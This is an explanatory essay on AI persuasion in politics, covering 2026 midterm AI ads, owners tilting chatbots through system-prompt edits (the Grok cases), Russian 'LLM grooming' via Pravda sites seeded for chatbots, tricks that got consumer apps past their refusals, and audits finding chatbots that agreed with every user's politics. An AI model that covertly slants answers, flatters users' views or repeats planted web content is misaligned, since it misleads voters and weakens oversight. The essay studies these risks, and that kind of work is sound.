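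Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that these operations achieved little. OpenAI rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (a campaign that stays within one community on one platform) to 6 (one that provokes a policy response or violence). None of the five operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2. Many used ChatGPT to reply to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

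Domestic campaigns also use fake accounts. Tadepalli cites an investigation in which the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, found hundreds of such accounts arguing against limits on selling Nvidia's chips to China. He doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but nobody seems to have measured their effect.

OpenAI can report only on operations it catches, and clumsy ones are probably easier to catch. It also can't see what people do with models they download and run themselves. The first report dates from 2024, when models were much less capable. These reports are good evidence that early AI campaigns failed to find an audience, but weaker evidence about later or more careful ones.

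*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) predicts that AI will make the most difference to groups that previously lacked the resources to produce much propaganda or monitor what people say. Large intelligence services already had the staff to do both. If this is right, the number of campaigns may grow faster than the influence of each one.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Most of the recorded AI persuasion in the November 2026 midterms was ordinary political advertising. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks American campaign advertising, had found at least 164 AI-generated or AI-enhanced ads and $80 million in spending on them (*At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle*, 2026). By mid-October, its estimate of the spending had risen to $137 million (*GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows*, 2026).

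Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, by the latest total, and Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads, according to Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026). Spending in the whole 2024 cycle was about $50,000, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026). The Wesleyan Media Project considers its own counts almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect.

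Many of the ads showed things that never happened. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that Republicans used AI to place their opponents beside polarizing Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Viewers may remember such a picture longer than any disclaimer.

AI-generated political ads don't seem to have had much effect. Kotran quotes a field report from Harvard's Ash Center that, by late October, had found no standout cases of deepfakes significantly misleading a group of voters. James Talarico, one of the most deepfaked candidates, won the Texas Senate race. Javaid reports in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use the technology.

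Tadepalli argues that if AI messages had changed many minds, the Republicans should have beaten their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is a weak test because the ads ran for months, so polls near election day would already have included voters the ads had persuaded. Polls can also be wrong for many other reasons, and the Republicans might have lost by more without the ads. The results make a large effect unlikely, but they can't rule out an effect of half a point.

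CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes how campaigns also used AI text conversations to hear from voters and sometimes to persuade them. Tadepalli cites one campaign's figures, in which only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

### The shortage of attention

Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that making an AI persuasive is easier than getting people's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Experiments pay people to read what the AI writes, but a campaign has to compete for attention with everything else on their phones.

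Political scientists divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) accounted for both steps when they compared chatbots with traditional campaign methods in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. According to Simon, they estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $75 with an LLM and $100 with traditional methods. At those rates, a campaign with $1 million could persuade roughly 13,000 to 21,000 voters with an LLM, compared with 10,000 without one.

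That saving is useful but modest, given that AI can produce the arguments almost for free. Most of the remaining cost must come from reaching people. Similarly, the $187 million that campaigns spent on AI ads in the midterms went to promoting the ads and doesn't include the cost of making them.

Models have become more persuasive since that estimate. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. However, more persuasive arguments have no effect on voters who delete the text message unread.

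People may also avoid a conversation when they know its purpose. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports that Americans and Britons considered political outreach less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom when it aimed to persuade. Britons were also less willing to take part. The drop among Americans was similar in size but not quite statistically significant. A covert campaign avoids this reaction unless people discover it.

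The usual reply is that a campaign doesn't need to move many people to win a close contest. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. AI can also affect what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on political behaviour in experiments. Both sides can be right, and which matters more depends on the size of the contest and the number of people reached.

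### From conversations to votes

A rough estimate of the votes a campaign changes is

votes changed = voters × share reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect left on election day.

Suppose an AI texts all one million voters in a contest. At the response rate above, 17,000 reply. Suppose they move by 21 percentage points, as people did after the openly persuasive conversation about economic policy, and that 40% of the effect remains a month later, as in the levers study. The table also includes a chatbot that argues covertly with its daily users. Their share of voters is assumed to be 24%, the share of American adults who use any chatbot daily.

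| Scenario | People reached | Effect | Share left | Votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts a month before the election, counting only the 15% of repliers who stay for an hour | 2,550 | 21 points | 40% | 214 |
| Texts a month before, counting everyone who replies | 17,000 | 21 points | 40% | 1,428 |
| Texts at least five months before, counting everyone who replies | 17,000 | 21 points | 15% | 536 |
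| Covert argument by a popular chatbot up to election day | 240,000 | 1 point | 100% | 2,400 |

The 15% in the third row is roughly the share of the AI's effect that remained in the follow-up to the contest with debaters. All four rows probably overstate the number of votes, because they count a new opinion about a policy as a new choice of candidate. Party loyalty makes people's choice of candidate harder to change.

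If every changed vote moves from one candidate to the other, the margin changes by twice as many votes. The 1,428 votes in the second row would then change the margin by 2,856 votes, or 0.29 percentage points. That could decide a very close race, but few races are that close, and campaigns don't know in advance which ones will be. Their opponents can also send their own texts, which would cancel out some of the effect.

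The covert chatbot changes the most votes even though it has the smallest effect on each person. This scenario requires one company's chatbot to argue with almost a quarter of voters for weeks without being exposed, and the true effect might be zero rather than 1 point. Still, the calculation suggests that a slant in a service people already use is a greater threat than fake accounts and campaign texts, because that service doesn't have to compete for their attention.

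### Doubt about genuine evidence

A campaign can do harm without persuading anyone of its message. When people learn that fake videos are common, they may also dismiss real ones, and a politician caught on camera can claim that the recording is fake. Researchers call this advantage the liar's dividend. Schroeder and colleagues add that some operators may want investigators to expose them, because exposure spreads distrust. People can also dismiss real users as bots.

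A warning about fake videos helps only if it makes people better at telling them from genuine ones. If it just makes people more suspicious, they will mostly reject genuine videos, because most of what they see is genuine. Suppose that 5 of the 100 political videos someone watches are fake, and that a warning makes them reject a random fifth of all the videos. On average, they will reject one fake video and 19 genuine ones.

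Some signs suggest people already doubt a lot of true material. Of the posts that users asked Grok to check in early 2026, it rated about half as true. But people doubted true reports before AI, and it is sensible to ask whether a post is true.

There is also evidence against a general collapse of trust. Gallup and Pew both found that Americans' trust in news rose between 2025 and the autumn of 2026, while spending on AI ads was growing fastest. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that people who can't trust strangers online may return to news organisations that have a reputation to lose. But most of the rise in Gallup's figures came from Republicans, which suggests that politics caused it rather than AI.

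### What has been tried against it

Several American states require campaigns to disclose AI in their ads, but the patchwork of state laws leaves many ads without disclosure, Franz and Ridout (2026) report in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had no disclosure.

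Better compliance with labeling rules may not reduce persuasion much. Covert operators won't label anything, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite a study titled *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*. Viewers can still learn from a label on a fake photograph that the event never happened, which matters more than whether a machine wrote an argument.

Warnings about AI have had more success. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a brief lesson about AI gives people some protection. In a separate experiment with 2,144 Americans, a message about possible bias in LLMs made a conversation with ChatGPT 28% less persuasive. The conversations covered economic policies on which the participants disagreed with most academic economists. If ChatGPT was arguing for the economists' view, the message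 reduced the effect of arguments that may well have been sound.

AI companies also train their models to refuse some requests, but these safeguards are unreliable. Before the midterms, researchers asked chatbots for material that could spread false claims about the election. Several produced realistic photographs, including one of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026).

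Platforms can look for coordination instead of judging what each post says, which avoids the question of who decides what is true. Schroeder and colleagues recommend constant monitoring for unusual patterns, with public audits. They accept that the operators of coordinated accounts will adapt and that real grassroots movements also produce sudden bursts of similar posts.

Even an accurate detector of fake accounts would wrongly flag many real users. On a platform with 10 million accounts, 1% of them fake, a detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of real users would flag 90,000 fake accounts and 99,000 real ones. If the platform banned every flagged account, it would ban more real users than fake ones. It would be safer to use a flag as a reason to review the account.

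Proof of personhood means asking users to show that they are human, for example with an identity document or a body scan. This could make thousands of fake accounts expensive to set up. But millions of people have no identity documents, scans put users' privacy at risk, and criminals can take over verified accounts. Dissidents and whistleblowers may also need to stay anonymous. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting people verify themselves once and then post under any name, with repeated checks to catch stolen accounts. They report no trial of how well this works.

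Fake accounts inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers, so platforms have a reason not to try very hard to remove them. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want audited counts of bot traffic and no advertising revenue for content that swarms spread. They also suggest a small subscription fee. A fee of $1 per account would hardly be noticeable to an ordinary user but would cost an operator with 100,000 accounts $100,000.

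## Who can tilt the answers, and whether people trust them

A chatbot's owner has the most control over what it tells people, but governments, website publishers and advertisers can also influence its answers.

### What an owner can change

The owner of a chatbot can tilt its answers by retraining the model, which takes time, or by editing the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation. Editing the prompt is quick and cheap, and users don't normally see it.

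The best documented cases involve Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). According to The Decoder (2025), someone changed Grok's system prompt in the early hours of 14 May 2025. Grok then began talking about "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI called the change unauthorised and said the person had got round its review process. xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, after Grok briefly censored some sources. This time the company promised stricter reviews, round-the-clock monitoring and publication of its system prompts.

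Publishing Grok's instructions let users read a new one in July telling the chatbot to assume media viewpoints are biased, according to *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). After that month's other instruction, about politically incorrect claims, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised, The Decoder reports.

xAI also described two problems that nobody had written into the instructions, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). When users asked Grok for its surname, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it looked up what Musk or xAI had said, apparently because it knew who had made it. xAI added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis. A chatbot can therefore pick up its owner's views without an order to do so.

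Changing a chatbot's prompt is an imprecise way to tilt its answers. The New York Times put questions from an ideology survey to Grok as xAI revised it. According to figures quoted by FlowingData (2025), by 11 July 2025 more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues.

Grok's tilt has sometimes been obvious. In November 2025 it generated answers saying that Musk was a better role model than Jesus and would beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Musk said users had tricked it. Kirschenbaum (2026), in *Grok is an Epistemic Weapon*, quotes a journalist's warning that other companies could tilt their chatbots less visibly. The worry is reasonable, but Grok's answers aren't evidence that other companies are doing this.

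More recent changes to Grok are harder to spot. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) compared Grok 3 with Grok 4.3. On abortion, Grok 3 moved towards the views of both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Timoneda points out that a test of Grok's average position would have missed this change.

An owner can also publish material for other companies' chatbots to find. Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok writes, opened in October 2025, and AI systems had cited it about 356,000 times by March 2026. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared Grokipedia's biographies of 1,614 American politicians with Wikipedia's. A language classifier estimated how likely the author of each sentence was to support conservatives or liberals.

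Grokipedia's biographies read as more conservative than Wikipedia's for about nine in ten Republicans, but for only about half of Democrats. On both sites, the author seemed more conservative when the politician's voting record was more conservative, but the slope was about twice as steep on Grokipedia (0.437 against 0.210). Biographies of Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money showed no detectable extra tilt. The researchers suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, which would polarise the encyclopedia without anyone planning it. However, their classifier can't fully distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's positions.

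Another audit, *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025), found that Grokipedia's entries on members of Congress and the British Parliament tended to cite lower-quality sources than Wikipedia's. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) used four LLMs to judge the neutrality of articles about politicians, and Grok rated its own encyclopedia as biased.

### Demands from governments

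In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires LLMs that federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. David Sacks, the administration's AI adviser, quoted in Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025), said the order's main target was diversity, equity and inclusion.

The neutrality condition bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can therefore keep a slant that it discloses, and the wording doesn't clearly cover an unintended slant.

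The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turned the order into contract terms. Agencies must ask sellers for a usage policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, user guides and a way to report biased answers. They may also ask for system prompts, the results of bias tests and any changes the seller made to satisfy a foreign government. If a seller refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The guidance exempts national security systems and expires in December 2027 unless the government extends it. In May 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for applying the guidance to its own purchases.

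These terms don't apply to the chatbots the public uses, but a company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to change one model for everyone than to maintain two. There is little sign of this so far. Brookings, a research institute, gave political quizzes to seven chatbots and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. That change could reflect Musk's own preferences just as easily as the government's.

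Officials can also apply pressure without making a rule. On 1 December 2026, Vice President JD Vance accused AI developers of pushing their politics on users. In an opinion piece, *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well*, Molloy (2026) objects that Vance overlooked Musk, the one owner who had been caught pushing his politics on users.

China goes much further. Its 2023 rules for generative AI require services open to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power. Such rules can also affect answers in other countries. When DeepSeek's chatbot became popular abroad in January 2025, users found that it would not discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

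A test of accuracy won't detect control through refusals, because a refusal contains no false statement. Refusals can also depend on language. In a study that Timoneda cites, Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when they were asked in Russian but only 19% in English. Outsiders usually can't tell whether such a gap comes from government pressure, a company's caution or a badly designed filter.

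### Pages written for chatbots to find

People with no access to a chatbot can still try to influence it through the pages it learns from or retrieves. The best known attempt is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned in February 2025 that the network seemed to be aimed more at chatbots than at human readers. The project called this tactic "LLM grooming".

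A month later, NewsGuard reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* disputes this, arguing that NewsGuard didn't publish all its questions, chose obscure ones, and grouped answers that repeated a falsehood with answers that flagged it.

In their own test, in April 2025, they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok the same 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, only 21 (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while calling the claim unverified or disputed.

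All 34 citations of the Pravda network came in answers to narrow questions, such as those about supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, and none came in the 96 answers about widely debunked claims. The researchers attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources have barely covered. If the network had influenced the models' training on a large scale, its claims would probably have turned up in answers to broader questions too. An informal retest by UTS (2025), an Australian university, found no Pravda citations.

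The two explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. No reliable source has covered an invented laboratory, so whoever invents one can fill the gap with dozens of pages. Lawfare describes both deliberate seeding and false stories that reach chatbots after spreading through many fringe sites. Flooding the web seems to have had little effect on answers about well-covered events, but it may work on invented or local ones. The test used only 13 questions and models from early 2025, so its 5% isn't an error rate for today's chatbots.

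### Advertising

Companies already pay for prominent places in search results and social media feeds. Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in their 2024 essay *AI and the Evolution of Social Media* that paid placement would be harder to notice in a conversation with a chatbot. Many people have learned to scroll past sponsored links, but if a chatbot recommends a toaster in the middle of a helpful answer, the user can't tell whether it is the best one or the manufacturer paid for the recommendation.

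In early 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT that are labelled and separate from the answers. This design avoids the problem Schneier and Sanders describe as long as OpenAI keeps to it. They warn of an incentive to make ads harder to distinguish from answers later, but they don't document a case in which an advertiser changed a chatbot's answer. They also note that Uber and Procter & Gamble cut their online advertising heavily and reported no loss of sales, so paid influence may be less effective than companies claim.

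Political advertisers could want the same access. They might only need to pay for a chatbot to mention crime more often when people ask about an election, rather than to recommend a candidate.

### How researchers measure slant

OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models for bias. OpenAI uses about 500 prompts worded with five different slants and grades the answers. Anthropic gives its model pairs of prompts from opposing sides and checks whether the model treats them alike. According to Timoneda, both tests use single questions, so they can't measure how a chatbot's answers change as it learns about the user.

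Many academics test models with political questionnaires. In one study that Timoneda cites, 25 of 26 models landed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. In another, most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums. So a questionnaire result may be a poor guide to how a model handles practical choices.

Other researchers have asked readers to judge the answers. In one study, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, more than 10,000 Americans rated 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning, though Republicans saw a stronger slant. Because both parties agreed, the result is hard to dismiss as partisan complaint. But readers may also call an answer slanted when it reports evidence that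 favours one side.

In June 2026, The Washington Post tested chatbots with questions from the same study. A reporter checked whether each 30-word answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 70%, while Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Even Arya, a model that the right-wing site Gab says it built on conservative principles, gave left-leaning arguments 12 times as often as right-leaning ones. OpenAI said it could not reproduce the findings, and Anthropic said they did not reflect ordinary use. The word limit probably made some answers more one-sided, since it left little room for a second argument.

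Timoneda tested how AI systems' answers vary with the user's stated politics. In 7,500 scripted conversations with six systems, the user mentioned a randomly assigned political identity during small talk, asked a question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT agreed with every user, while Google's Gemma refused to answer anyone. Anthropic's Claude answered 35% of strongly conservative users and almost nobody else, but it did not adopt their views. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six systems gave much the same answer to every user.

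Shortly before the November 2026 midterms, the research studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. GPT-6.1 Sol named the Democrat in 97% of its answers and Grok 4.7 named the Republican in 92%, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Both models often went against local majorities, with GPT naming the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts and Grok naming the Republican in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic ones.

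*Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the consumer apps refused the same request, but that the study's leader, Tapan Parikh, could get similar recommendations from them with simple tricks. Few voters were likely to try them, since only 8% of Americans told Pew they used chatbots for election information.

Grok's politics look quite different from one test to the next.

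| Test | Method | Result for Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford-led study, models from 2025 | readers rate answers | the most left-leaning model, according to freesystems, in *AI’s Political Architecture*, an account by one of the researchers |
| Schaul, June 2026 | a reporter sorts the arguments | more right-leaning answers than any other model, but still more left-leaning ones |
| Timoneda, September 2026 | users reveal their politics | agrees with conservatives, gives liberals centrist answers on abortion |
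| Bot Mutiny, October 2026 | forced choice of candidate | Republican in 92% of answers |

xAI changed Grok between these tests, which explains part of the difference. Web search probably explains more. When Convovo switched it off, Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). With search on, its results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the website of the conservative group Turning Point Action in 23%. But the model writes its own search queries, so a slant in the results may begin with the model.

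### Why nobody agrees on a neutral answer

Every measurement of slant compares an answer with something else. In the Post's test, OpenAI's and DeepSeek's models argued against the death penalty, which puts them to the left of the American public, most of whom have supported it for decades. In Denmark, which abolished the death penalty long ago, the same answer would be unremarkable. When Danish researchers gave chatbots a candidate test from Denmark's 2022 election, the models came out at or to the left of the Danish centre, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026).

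Giving both sides equal space doesn't keep politics out of a chatbot's answers, because deciding which views deserve a hearing is itself a political choice. When the Post asked whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, Gemini gave both sides equal space, while none of the other models it asked offered an argument for conquest. Following experts doesn't avoid the problem either, because they can't settle questions of values such as the death penalty.

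Bloomberg reports that Forum AI found chatbots' election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources 90% of the time. That figure combines all three faults, so a reader can't tell how many of the answers were politically slanted.

In the study of perceived slant, people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party's views. This gives companies a better incentive than the one that encourages sycophancy, but they still have to decide what counts as neutral on each question.

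### Who trusts chatbots

In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security researcher Bruce Schneier predicted that people would mistake chatbots for friends because they talk like friends, when they are really services run by companies with their own interests. Surveys since then suggest that most people don't trust chatbots much, at least for news.

In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 20% of respondents trusted news from chatbots, compared with 37% who trusted news in general. Trust in chatbot news was 44% among people who used chatbots and 17% among those who did not. Using chatbots may build trust, or people who already trust them may be more likely to try them, and a single survey can't separate these explanations.

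Trust in chatbots and their use for news vary widely between countries. Britain is the lowest of the countries surveyed on both measures, with only 6% of people trusting chatbots' answers and 4% using them for news. Where more people trust chatbots, more people tend to use them for news. This link is weaker for social media, probably because people often come across news in a feed by accident but choose to ask a chatbot.

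In the youngest age group, 17% of people use chatbots for news, compared with 5% in the oldest. People who call themselves very left-wing and very right-wing are about equally likely to do so (16% and 15%), and both groups are more likely to than average. The political scientist Sean Westwood told the Post that neither Democrats nor Republicans in the United States trust AI to be neutral. But the experiments with Grok's fact-checks showed that opinions divide by party when people see a particular bot's name.

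### Trusting the right answers

More trust isn't always better. What matters is whether people accept right answers more often than wrong ones:

discernment = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted.

Someone who believes everything or nothing scores zero on telling true from false. Suppose a chatbot gets 88 of 100 news questions right, the average in one test from February 2026. A person who accepts every answer gains 88 true beliefs and 12 false ones. A person who rejects a random quarter of the answers avoids three false beliefs but misses 22 true ones. A person who rejects half of the wrong answers and only 5% of the right ones avoids six false beliefs and misses about four true ones. A survey that measures only how much people trust chatbots can't show whether they reject answers at random or are more likely to reject wrong ones.

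The experiments give little reason to think people are discerning. Participants in the contest between AI and debaters were hardly more likely to suspect dishonesty when a persuader made more false claims. Fact-checks by an earlier LLM sometimes made people worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

People can also miss a political slant. Belshaw's *So apparently I should be using ChatGPT* quotes an article that describes an experiment by Jillian Fisher and others. Democrats who talked to a model with a Republican bias became much more likely to take Republican positions, and Republicans who talked to a model with a Democratic bias moved the other way. The effect was stronger when the researchers had not told people about the bias, so a warning seems to help, but someone first has to know that the model is biased.

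The Reuters Institute found that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original source, with the share ranging from 26% in Denmark to 56% in South Korea. They were more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they click through to verify a story.

### Trust in the institutions behind the answers

BBC research found that people are more likely to trust a chatbot's answer if it cites a brand such as the BBC, even if the answer is wrong, CJR reports. The chatbot's mistakes can also reduce trust in the brand, since many people say they would trust a news organisation less if an AI summary misreported it.

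There is less evidence that trust moves the other way, from a chatbot to the newspapers and agencies it cites. About a third of people who use chatbots for news ask them whether a source is reliable. This is especially common in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, and in countries where few people trust the news, such as Hungary and Romania. If the chatbot's answers are accurate, they could lead people to good reporting they would otherwise have dismissed, but people could also come to trust only the sources a chatbot rates as reliable.

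An owner could exploit that role. In February 2025 Musk posted a screenshot in which Grok called the technology publication The Information "garbage" and recommended X instead. NBC News asked Grok the same question and got a favourable description of the publication, so the screenshot may not show Grok's usual answer.

Few people have replaced those institutions with chatbots so far. Only 1% of respondents in the Reuters Institute's survey call AI their main source of news. To find out whether trust carries over, researchers would need to follow the same people for months, recording which chatbot answers they read and how their trust in the cited institutions changed.

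### What the safeguards would catch

Published system prompts let outsiders see blunt instructions, such as the July 2025 one about biased media. But they reveal nothing about retraining, and readers have to take the company's word that the published text is the one in use. Begeek reports that Convovo noticed extra instructions, hidden from the person asking, in some of its requests to Grok. A published prompt also wouldn't have shown in advance that Grok would look up Musk's opinions.

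Outside audits can detect a tilt from the answers, whatever caused it. *Don't Change My View* (2025) describes a method for detecting ideological steering. The method worked when the researchers rewrote Grok 4's prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview, but they tried only that one change to Grok's prompt, and a company might make a subtler one. Audits also go out of date quickly. Fortune (2025) reports that during the 2024 presidential campaign, researchers put 12,000 election questions to a dozen models almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers. Few groups could afford to do that. A good audit would also have to use the consumer apps and vary the user's politics, or it could miss the kind of change Timoneda found.

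Competing models limit any one owner's power and make an unusual answer easier to notice. But GPT and Grok agreed on fewer than 10% of the midterm races, so a user could choose the model that supports their party. Competitors can also share a slant. Gab wanted a conservative model, but its model mostly gave left-leaning arguments, presumably because it was trained on much the same text as the others.

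Public-service chatbots would be accountable to the public instead of shareholders or advertisers. Schneier proposes models built by universities, non-profit groups or governments, with political oversight and open access. This would remove some commercial incentives but give governments another way to apply pressure. Public ownership also doesn't guarantee trust across party lines. In 26 countries with public broadcasters, 37% of people think public-service news has a positive effect and 22% think it has a negative one. The gaps between left and right are very large in Britain, Germany, Spain and the United States.

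Source labels could warn readers about Pravda sites or partisan outlets that look like local newspapers. Chatbots rarely give such warnings themselves. In the Pravda study, 30 answers cited the network without using it to support a false claim, and only one explicitly identified a Pravda site as a source of disinformation. But labels can't show what a chatbot left out, and readers who distrust the organisation behind the ratings may ignore them. A reassuring label on a respected source could even make a wrong answer more convincing, as the BBC's name did. Labels would also need a check that the cited page exists and supports the answer. When CJR asked Grok-3 to identify 200 news articles from quotations in early 2025, 102 of its links led to error pages.
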